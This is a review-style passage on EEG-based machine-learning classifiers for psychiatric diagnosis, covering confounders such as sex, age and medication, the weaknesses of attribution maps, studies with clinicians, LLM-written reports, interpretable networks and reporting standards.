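In *Sex‐related patterns in the electroencephalogram and their relevance in machine learning classifiers*, Jochmann, Seibel and colleagues (2023) trained a very small network to tell men from women by their clinical EEG. It reached 78 percent balanced accuracy on 142 new patients. Relevance was concentrated at heartbeats, which exposed an artefact. After the researchers removed it, along with eye artefacts, relevance was spread evenly over time, yet accuracy fell only to 74 percent. The relevance map had revealed one shortcut but did not show what else the network relied on.

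Jochmann and colleagues learned more by altering the recordings. When they shuffled the time points within each segment, which destroys all rhythms but keeps the pattern across the scalp, a retrained network still reached 68 percent accuracy. Accuracy was no longer reliably above chance when they shifted the channels relative to one another, which keeps the rhythms but destroys the scalp pattern. They suspect that men's and women's heads conduct the signals differently. If so, the network is detecting anatomy, which a map of important electrodes or frequency bands would not reveal.

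### Age and medication in the Zagreb cohort

The depression classifier of Šarčević and Frid shows how these limits apply to a psychiatric diagnosis. They describe their patients and controls, recorded in Zagreb, as approximately matched by age and sex. The match is good for women but not for men:

| | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 37, mean age 36.9 | 32, mean age 35.9 |
| Men | 33, mean age 45.2 | 38, mean age 36.2 |

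The nine-year gap among the men is about 0.8 standard deviations. If ages follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, someone who knew only a man's age could guess his group correctly about 65 percent of the time. The network classified 91 percent of all participants correctly, so age cannot account for most of its success. But the network could still use signals that reveal age to classify some of the men, and the map would include those signals.

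Medication could account for much more. The controls took no psychiatric drugs, whereas people treated for moderate to severe depression in a psychiatric hospital usually do. If 58 of the 70 patients took such drugs, a network that detected only the drugs' effects, and did so perfectly, would correctly classify those 58 patients and all 70 controls. This total of 128 out of 140 matches the number that Šarčević and Frid report.

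Psychiatric drugs change the EEG. *Brainwaves under medication*, an analysis of 24,000 recordings, cites many studies in which these drugs altered band power, coherence and responses to stimuli. They affect some of the same frequency bands as the supposed signs of illness. According to *Associations between psychotropic drugs and rsEEG connectivity and network characteristics*, researchers have linked schizophrenia to more delta and theta and less alpha, and depression mainly to more theta and beta. Benzodiazepines, which many patients take for anxiety or sleep, are well known to raise beta power. In 2,083 hospital patients, *A computational pipeline for a neurotransmitter-centric analysis* found more delta activity in those taking drugs that block dopamine, as most antipsychotics do. The extra delta could reflect either the drugs or the illness, because people who take antipsychotics often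 have a psychotic illness.

Two findings suggest that drugs are not the whole explanation. *Characteristics of single-channel electroencephalogram in depression during conversation with noise reduction technology* found differences between patients on and off certain drugs at some frequencies, but unmedicated patients also differed from healthy controls, at similar frequencies to medicated patients. Drug effects are also not always easy for a classifier to use. The 38 patients in one of Racz and Csukly's data sets were taking medication, yet the three classifiers that worked on segments were right only 59 to 68 percent of the time on new people.

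Sex is another likely source of differences in the beta band. The first deep-learning study to predict sex from EEG, *Predicting sex from brain rhythms with deep learning*, exceeded 80 percent accuracy and found the differences mainly in beta. Bučková, Brunovský and colleagues (2020) then tested this in 134 patients with depression in *Predicting Sex From EEG*. Women had a larger share of beta power at all 19 electrodes, both before and after four weeks of treatment. With equal numbers of men and women, average beta alone identified sex with about 70 percent accuracy. More recent networks do better. *Advancing EEG prediction with deep learning and uncertainty estimation* reports about 91 percent accuracy on 356 new people, both with EEGNet and with an Inception network, the same family as Šarčević and Frid's network.

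The Zagreb groups have similar proportions of women, but the groups in several public data sets do not. According to the counts in *Machine Learning Fairness for Depression Detection using EEG Data* (2025), women make up 43 percent of patients and 29 percent of controls in the Malaysian data set that Ellis and colleagues used, 46 and 31 percent in a second data set, and 74 and 53 percent in a third. In each, labelling every woman as depressed and every man as healthy would be right for 57 or 58 percent of people. A network could combine this small advantage with others.

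No attribution map can separate these causes. If illness raised patients' beta power in one hospital and a benzodiazepine raised it in another, but the recordings were identical, training would produce the same network in both, and any explanation method would give the same map. The information that distinguishes the two cases is in the patients' medical records.

### Designs that separate illness from confounder

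The simplest check would be for Šarčević and Frid to retrain and test their network on only the women already in the study, whose average ages differ by just one year between groups. If accuracy and the channel ranking stayed much the same, the age gap among the men would probably not matter. To check for sex bias, Jochmann and colleagues similarly recommend training separate networks on men and women and comparing how well they detect the illness in each sex.

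Medication is harder to balance, because few controls take psychiatric drugs. Researchers can instead recruit patients who take none, as Yi and colleagues did in their study of men. Antidepressants and sex therefore cannot explain the perfect accuracy they report, and age is unlikely to, because it was similar in both groups. Stopping medication before the recording is a weaker solution. In the data set of 14 patients with schizophrenia, all had been off medication for at least seven days, but some drugs act for longer than that, and withdrawal may also affect the EEG.

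Even unmedicated patients differ from healthy volunteers in ways that are not specific to the diagnosis. In Yi and colleagues' study, 31 of the 40 patients had severe anxiety on a rating scale, while the controls had answered newspaper advertisements and posters. The network may have detected anxiety, tense muscles or poor sleep. Comparing the patients with people who have another disorder, such as an anxiety disorder, would test this, especially if both groups took similar drugs. It would also be closer to clinical practice, where psychiatrists more often have to decide between two disorders than between depression and health. Khaleghi and colleagues partly did this by comparing neurological patients with and without depression, though without data on medication.

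Testing a classifier on data from a new site helps control for the effects of the recording equipment and the room. *Beyond Augmentation* (2026) trains a depression classifier on the Malaysian recordings and reserves a second data set of 24 patients and 29 controls for testing. The second laboratory used 128 electrodes, so the researchers had to map its recordings onto the standard 19. Such tests are rare, and none of the 95 schizophrenia papers that Racz and Csukly reviewed reported results across data sets.

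A good result at a new site does not rule out confounders that both sites share. In both of these depression data sets, women make up a larger share of the patients than of the controls, so a network that relied partly on sex would still benefit from doing so in the second one. The same applies to medication if patients at both sites take similar drugs.

Researchers can also check whether a network's latent space contains the confounder. They average the embeddings of each person's segments, fit a simple classifier that predicts age, sex or medication, and test it on people whose data were not used to train either model. They should do this only among controls for age and sex, and only among patients for medication. Otherwise the classifier can partly predict these variables from the diagnosis. If the prediction fails in a reasonably large sample, the network is unlikely to depend on the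 confounder. If it succeeds, the information is available, but the network may not use it.

Researchers can also test whether the network's output varies with the confounder. None of the healthy controls has depression, so if their predicted probability of depression rises with age, age is affecting the prediction. With the 70 Zagreb controls, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.24 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so the test would miss a weak effect. The equivalent test for medication compares the network's output for patients who take a drug with its output for equally ill patients who don't.

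When nearly all patients and no controls take medication, removing information about medication from the latent space would also remove information about the diagnosis, just as removing personal identity does. Statistical adjustment fails for the same reason. Researchers then have to record more people, either unmedicated patients or people who take the same drugs for another condition.

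## Whether explanations help clinicians diagnose

Researchers often support an attribution map by noting that it agrees with earlier findings, and a clinician would probably judge it similarly. A map can be plausible in this sense without making diagnosis more accurate, and in psychiatry it is very easy for a map to seem plausible.

### How easily a map matches the literature

In their depression maps, Ma and Wang marked six frontal electrodes out of 19 as clinically relevant to patients (F3, F4, F7, F8, Fp1 and Fp2) and three others as relevant to healthy controls (O1, O2 and Pz). They do not say whether they chose these electrodes before seeing the maps. For the CBraMod model, the five electrodes that integrated gradients scored highest for patients included three of the six frontal ones. Ma and Wang describe this as consistent with earlier reports of frontal abnormalities in depression.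 Five electrodes drawn at random would have an 89 percent chance of including at least one of the six, and a 15 percent chance of including at least three.

The match for controls was closer. All three posterior electrodes were in the top five, which would happen by chance only 1 percent of the time. However, alpha at the back of the head is usually the most prominent rhythm in a resting EEG, so a map that followed only signal strength could match just as well. In the EEGMamba model, the same method's top five for controls were F7, Fp1, Fp2, T3 and T4. None of these is on the list for controls, and three are on the list for patients.

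A match is informative only if good maps produce it more often than bad ones do. Suppose that 95 percent of maps from networks that had learned a real sign of depression highlight at least one of the six frontal electrodes, and that 89 percent of random maps do too. Someone who thought a map had a 50 percent chance of being good should raise that to only 52 percent after seeing a match.

Frequency bands leave even more room for a map to agree with earlier findings. Ma and Wang's map for patients had high scores for delta and theta at the front and sides of the head and for beta near the centre. They cite studies that found "altered" beta power, which could mean an increase or a decrease. They attribute part of the gamma scores to muscle activity. The map did not show frontal alpha asymmetry, which they count among the known signs of depression, so they suggest that the model uses this information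 implicitly. They would presumably also have counted the asymmetry as support if it had appeared. However, Heitmann and colleagues' pooled analysis found no reliable difference in frontal alpha asymmetry.

The same thing happens in autism research. Martelli and colleagues describe a frequently reported "U-shaped" profile, with more delta, theta, beta and gamma power and less alpha. The profile includes all five bands, so a map that highlights any of them fits it. Shama and colleagues found that delta contributed most to correct autism classifications and alpha to correct control classifications. They could cite earlier studies for both findings, although their best model classified only 66 percent of people correctly.

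Haufe and colleagues point out that experts might also reject a correct explanation if the network uses a real pattern that nobody has described yet. They warn that people can adjust their beliefs to fit incorrect explanations and then judge later explanations by those beliefs.

### Fairer tests of plausibility

One remedy is to fix the prediction in advance. For example, researchers could use Heitmann and colleagues' review to predict that beta will have the highest score of the five bands in patients, and that beta power will be higher in patients than in controls. They would register both predictions before training the network and use recordings not included in the review. If delta then scored highest, the first prediction would have failed, regardless of other findings about delta.

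Another is to compare the map with maps from networks that cannot have learned anything about the disorder. Researchers would shuffle the diagnoses among people, keeping each person's segments together, train a new network and compute its map in the same way. After doing this n times, they would count the number m of shuffled maps that match the literature at least as well as the real one. The p-value is

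p = (m + 1) / (n + 1).

If 14 of 99 shuffled maps also had three or more of the six frontal electrodes in their top five, p would be 0.15. This comparison accounts for signal strength and volume conduction because both also affect the shuffled maps. Reaching p = 0.05 requires training at least 19 extra networks, which is practical for a small convolutional network but takes a lot of computation for a foundation model.

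Researchers could give experts a similar test by showing them pairs of maps, one from the real network and one from a shuffled network, and asking which came from the real one. Someone guessing would get at least 15 of 20 pairs right only 2 percent of the time. If experts can't tell the maps apart, their opinion that the real one looks plausible is weak evidence that it is accurate.

A map that passes these tests could still reflect medication or another confounder. Even a map that shows a real sign of illness may not help a psychiatrist, and only a study with clinicians can establish whether it does.

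### Studies with clinicians

No published study appears to have measured whether psychiatrists diagnose more accurately when they see an explanation of an EEG classifier. None of the 11 autism studies that Martelli and colleagues reviewed was a trial with clinicians, and eight only analysed existing recordings. This gap is common in research on explanation methods. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys which found that about 20 percent of evaluations involve users, and about 5 percent involve real users doing their real task.

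The closest evidence comes from intensive care and sleep medicine. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, built a network that sorts the EEGs of critically ill patients into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and "other". Its explanation is built in rather than post hoc, because the network calculates its answer from how similar a new recording is to stored examples, called prototypes. Users see the new recording next to a similar prototype, along with a bar chart of the predicted classes.

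Eight people completed the study, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, none of them an EEG expert. Each classified the same 100 recordings once with the system and once without it, in random order, two weeks apart. Average accuracy was 47 percent without the system and 71 percent with it, and all eight improved. Decisions took an average of 25 seconds without the system and 32 seconds with it.

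This is a large improvement, but no participant saw the bar chart without the prototype, so they might have done just as well if the system had shown only its answer. Barnett and colleagues also chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, so the result may not apply to ambiguous ones, where help would be most valuable.

Kraft and colleagues had eight professional sleep scorers each mark arousals, brief interruptions of sleep visible in the EEG, in about 12 hours of recordings. They compared the scorers working alone, with a "black-box" system that only proposed events, and with a "white-box" system that also showed its confidence and DeepLIFT maps of the ten most important channels. Some of the help was available from the start, and some only when the scorers reviewed their finished work.

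When scorers used the system to review their work, the median improvement in identifying individual events was about 30 percent higher with the white-box version than with the black-box one. Scoring took longer with the white-box version. Most scorers preferred to have the system's help from the start, which was faster than using it for review. Seven of the eight scorers said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

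These results are the best available evidence that explanations can help people read an EEG, but they don't show that the DeepLIFT maps were responsible, because the white-box system also displayed confidence scores. The main standard of accuracy also favoured agreement with the system, because it was the same set of expert annotations that Kraft and colleagues had used to train it. One of their measures makes this easy to see. The benefit ratio is

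B = (F_team − F_human) / (F_AI − F_human),

where F is a score that combines missed events and false alarms. A scorer who accepted every proposal without looking would get B = 1, the same as the system alone. Kraft and colleagues acknowledge, about a related measure, that a high value may reflect compliance rather than improvement.

### When the classifier is wrong

An explanation should help clinicians reject wrong outputs as well as accept correct ones. Average accuracy cannot show whether it does. Suppose a classifier chooses between two diagnoses, and a map makes clinicians 10 percentage points more likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong:

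| | Follow correct outputs | Follow wrong outputs | Clinicians' accuracy if the classifier is 70 percent accurate | Clinicians' accuracy if it is 50 percent accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the map | 80% | 50% | 71% | 65% |
| With the map | 90% | 60% | 75% | 65% |

In the first setting, the map would raise clinicians' accuracy by 4 points in a trial, even though it made them worse at noticing the classifier's errors. In the second, perhaps a new hospital with different equipment, the benefit would disappear. If the classifier were right less than half the time, the map would lower their accuracy.

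Experiments in other fields suggest that this is a real risk. Kraft and colleagues cite two studies in which explanations made it harder for people to detect errors. They also cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which users often followed wrong suggestions unless the software prompted them to think first. Haufe and colleagues cite a growing number of studies that found no link between providing explanations and how well people and AI perform together. However, Kraft and colleagues also describe a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists became more accurate when an explanation pointed to features of the image they were viewing. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experienced clinicians did not benefit significantly. This could be relevant to Barnett and colleagues' result, since none of their participants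 was an EEG expert.

Measuring how much clinicians rely on a system requires observing what they do, not just asking whether they trust it. In another study by Gaube and colleagues, clinicians said they were sceptical of advice from AI but relied on it anyway.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) has a design that psychiatric EEG research could copy. It recruited 85 clinical participants to judge chest X-rays with advice from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. The advice came alone, with a saliency map, with a written explanation, or with both. Each participant saw 20 cases per condition, and the AI was wrong on about six of them. Across all participants, that gives roughly 500 cases of incorrect advice per condition, enough to measure responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. Participants also rated how useful each explanation was, so the researchers could compare perceived and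 actual usefulness.

### What a clinician can check

The results from intensive care and sleep medicine may not carry over to psychiatry, because the patterns in those fields are visible in the recording. If a system marks a seizure or an epileptic spike, a neurologist can check the same seconds of the recording and disagree. This check is imperfect, since Tang and colleagues note that even trained neurologists often disagree about which waveforms are epileptic discharges, and in Barnett and colleagues' data two raters chose the same label for only 52 percent of recordings.

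A psychiatrist who sees a map with high beta scores at F3 has no visible feature to look for in the EEG. The beta difference that Heitmann and colleagues found is an average over minutes of recording. If beta power follows a bell curve, that difference puts the average patient at only about the 70th percentile of healthy people, and nobody could see a difference that small in the trace.

Software could make the claim easier to check by showing the measurement, for example "beta power at F3: 70th percentile for unmedicated women aged 30 to 40". A psychiatrist would recognise this as a weak reason for a diagnosis, whereas a red patch on a drawing of the head does not show how unusual the signal is. Calculating the percentile would require a large reference sample of people whose medication is known, and the result would still miss anything the network detected in combinations of channels.

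The standard of truth also differs, since experts in intensive care label the EEG itself, while a psychiatric diagnosis comes from an interview. A fair trial would therefore let psychiatrists interview the patient, or watch a recorded interview, before showing them the classifier's output. It would compare their decisions with an independent diagnosis, perhaps made by a panel with access to a year of follow-up. Without the interview, the trial would measure how well an EEG replaces information that psychiatrists normally have.

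### Reports written by language models

Ma and Wang's system also uses a large language model to write a report. The model receives the results of the faithfulness tests and the highest-scoring channels, time intervals and frequency bands. Ma and Wang prompt it to relate these features to the functions of brain regions and the meaning of brain rhythms, and to attach confidence scores to uncertain inferences. The report is meant to let clinicians without a computing background understand the reasons for a prediction.

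Ma and Wang describe this step but do not evaluate it. They report no clinician ratings, no count of factual errors and no comparison with human-written reports. The written report does not change the scores or the faithfulness results, but Ma and Wang suggest that the language model's judgement of whether a map makes physiological sense can serve as supplementary evidence that the map is valid. This repeats the plausibility argument, and a language model trained on a very large literature can cite a supporting study for almost any electrode.

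Describing a map in words also tends to remove uncertainty. A map may show only that alpha at O1 raised one network's output for "healthy". If the same electrode scores low in a patient, a report could easily describe this as "reduced posterior alpha activity, consistent with depression". That is a claim about the patient's brain, and the attribution does not show whether alpha activity was lower or higher. Ma and Wang's maps ranged from almost perfectly faithful to worse than useless, depending on the model and method, but a fluent paragraph can read equally well in either case.

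The simplest test would be to give the language model maps from networks trained on shuffled diagnoses. If it described these maps as confidently as maps from networks trained on the real diagnoses, clinicians should not use its reports. Researchers could also check each sentence of a report against the numbers in the prompt and count the claims those numbers don't support.

### Bands and brain regions instead of voltages

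Clinicians describe an EEG by its rhythms and the region they come from, not by the voltage at a given millisecond. Shama and colleagues therefore designed EEG-PRISM to convert voltage scores into scores for frequencies and brain locations without retraining the network.

The conversion to frequencies is exact, but the conversion to locations estimates activity at more than 5,000 places from a few dozen electrodes, and many different patterns of brain activity would produce the same recording. Shama and colleagues prove that any error in this estimate carries over to the map in proportion. In simulations with one active source, the centre of the highest-scoring area was on average about 3 cm from the true location. For real recordings they used one standard brain for everyone, and the true error is unknown.

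They argue that frequencies and locations are also more informative than voltages because their scores are more concentrated. In the seizure data, the range of scores divided by their mean was 4 for voltages, 8 for locations and 215 for frequencies. But EEG power is concentrated at low frequencies, and the method multiplies each frequency's score by that frequency's strength, so much of this concentration could come from the recordings rather than from the network. A concentrated map is easier for clinicians to read, but it could mislead them if it is wrong.

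Shama and colleagues compared their seizure maps with clinicians' notes. Delta and theta were the most important frequency bands in the maps. Theta appeared in 43 percent of patients' notes and delta in 35 percent, compared with about 12 percent each for alpha and beta. This is a better check than comparing the maps with the literature, because the notes describe the same patients. However, no clinicians used the maps to make a decision, and psychiatric patients have no equivalent notes on where or in which band their illness appears.

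### Networks built to be readable

Another option is to build a network that people can interpret directly. *New avenues for understanding what deep networks learn from EEG* (2025) tests two such networks on normal and abnormal clinical EEGs from Temple University Hospital. The first, EEG-InvNet, is invertible, so it can turn any point in its latent space into an EEG signal. Inverting the centre of each class gives a typical "healthy" and a typical "pathological" recording. The network classified 85.5 percent of test recordings correctly, slightly more than EEGNet.

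These typical recordings are hard to interpret. If the healthy one contains a strong alpha rhythm at O1, for example, the rhythm may affect the network's output only in combination with something else. The researchers therefore also searched for a signal at one electrode that would favour a class whatever the other electrodes recorded, but for several electrodes they found none.

The second network, EEG-CosNet, is small enough to draw in full. It has 64 filters, each with a set of electrode weights and a one-second waveform. For each filter k, it forms the weighted sum of electrodes s_k, measures how closely each second of that sum resembles the waveform f_k, and averages over time:

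P(abnormal) = σ(Σ c_k × average of |cos(s_k, f_k)|),

where c_k is the filter's weight in the decision and σ is the logistic function. The cosine is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no resemblance. It ignores overall amplitude, so the network responds to the shape of the signal and not to its absolute strength.

The researchers trained a smaller network, EEG-CosNet, to imitate EEG-InvNet. It classified 82.6 percent of the 276 test recordings correctly, 2.9 points (8 recordings) fewer than EEG-InvNet. The two networks gave the same answer for 88.8 percent of recordings. For the other 31, EEG-CosNet's filters cannot explain what EEG-InvNet did, so a hospital that wanted a faithful explanation would have to use EEG-CosNet for the diagnosis as well.

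Some readable networks lose no accuracy. Barnett and colleagues' prototype network distinguished the EEG patterns better than the opaque network whose weights it started from. But only its last steps are readable. A user can see that a new recording resembles a prototype, but not whether the match depends on amplitude, rhythm or something else.

EEG-InvNet and EEG-CosNet proved most useful for generating a hypothesis. Both highlighted very slow activity, below 0.5 Hz, at the front of the head. The researchers then compared the recordings directly and found that this activity was weaker in abnormal EEGs. A network that received only these slow frequencies still classified 75.4 percent of recordings correctly. The researchers suggest that patients may have moved their eyes less, in which case the network had partly learned to detect eye movements.

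If a model is simple enough to read, its explanation is faithful because the explanation is the model, but the other problems remain. Haufe and colleagues stress that even a weighted sum can rely on suppressor variables. A small model mainly leaves researchers fewer inputs to investigate.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic software, to be designed so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. It does not prescribe attribution maps or any other method. This duty is not yet in force for AI in medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies it from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until August 2028 at the latest.

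The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. Barnett and colleagues cite them as a call for interpretability, but they are only recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice. The exemption does not cover software that analyses signals such as EEG, so adding an explanation to an EEG-based depression classifier would not exempt it.

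A developer could meet a requirement for interpretable output with a map that no clinician has tested. Clear information about the classifier's accuracy, intended patients and known failures may better help clinicians use its output appropriately.

### What to report before a clinician sees the map

Martelli and colleagues propose that autism studies should, at minimum, compare maps across random seeds and data splits, alter the highlighted features to see whether the output changes, and compare several attribution methods. These checks concern the network, but clinical use also requires evidence about the patients and the people who will read the maps. A clinical map will usually describe one patient, so the tests should cover individual maps as well as group averages.

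| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Accuracy per person, in people and at a site not used for training |
| Groups | Age, sex, medication, other diagnoses and recording site, for patients and controls separately |
| Calculation | Method and rule, baseline and the output it produces, treatment of signs, segments included |
| Faithfulness | Fall in output after removing the highest-scored parts, compared with random removal and with removal by amplitude |
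| Stability | Agreement between retrained networks, next to the agreement expected by chance |
| Recordings | Size and direction of the group difference in the highlighted signal, measured in new people |
| Plausibility | Predictions fixed in advance, and how often maps from shuffled diagnoses match them equally well |
| Written report | Share of statements that go beyond the map, and what the software writes about shuffled maps |
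| Clinicians | Accuracy after the interview alone, with the output added, and with the map added, separately for correct and wrong outputs |

The study with clinicians is the most expensive, so it makes sense to do it last, with a map that has passed the other tests. Most of the other work requires only computing time and better records of who the participants were.
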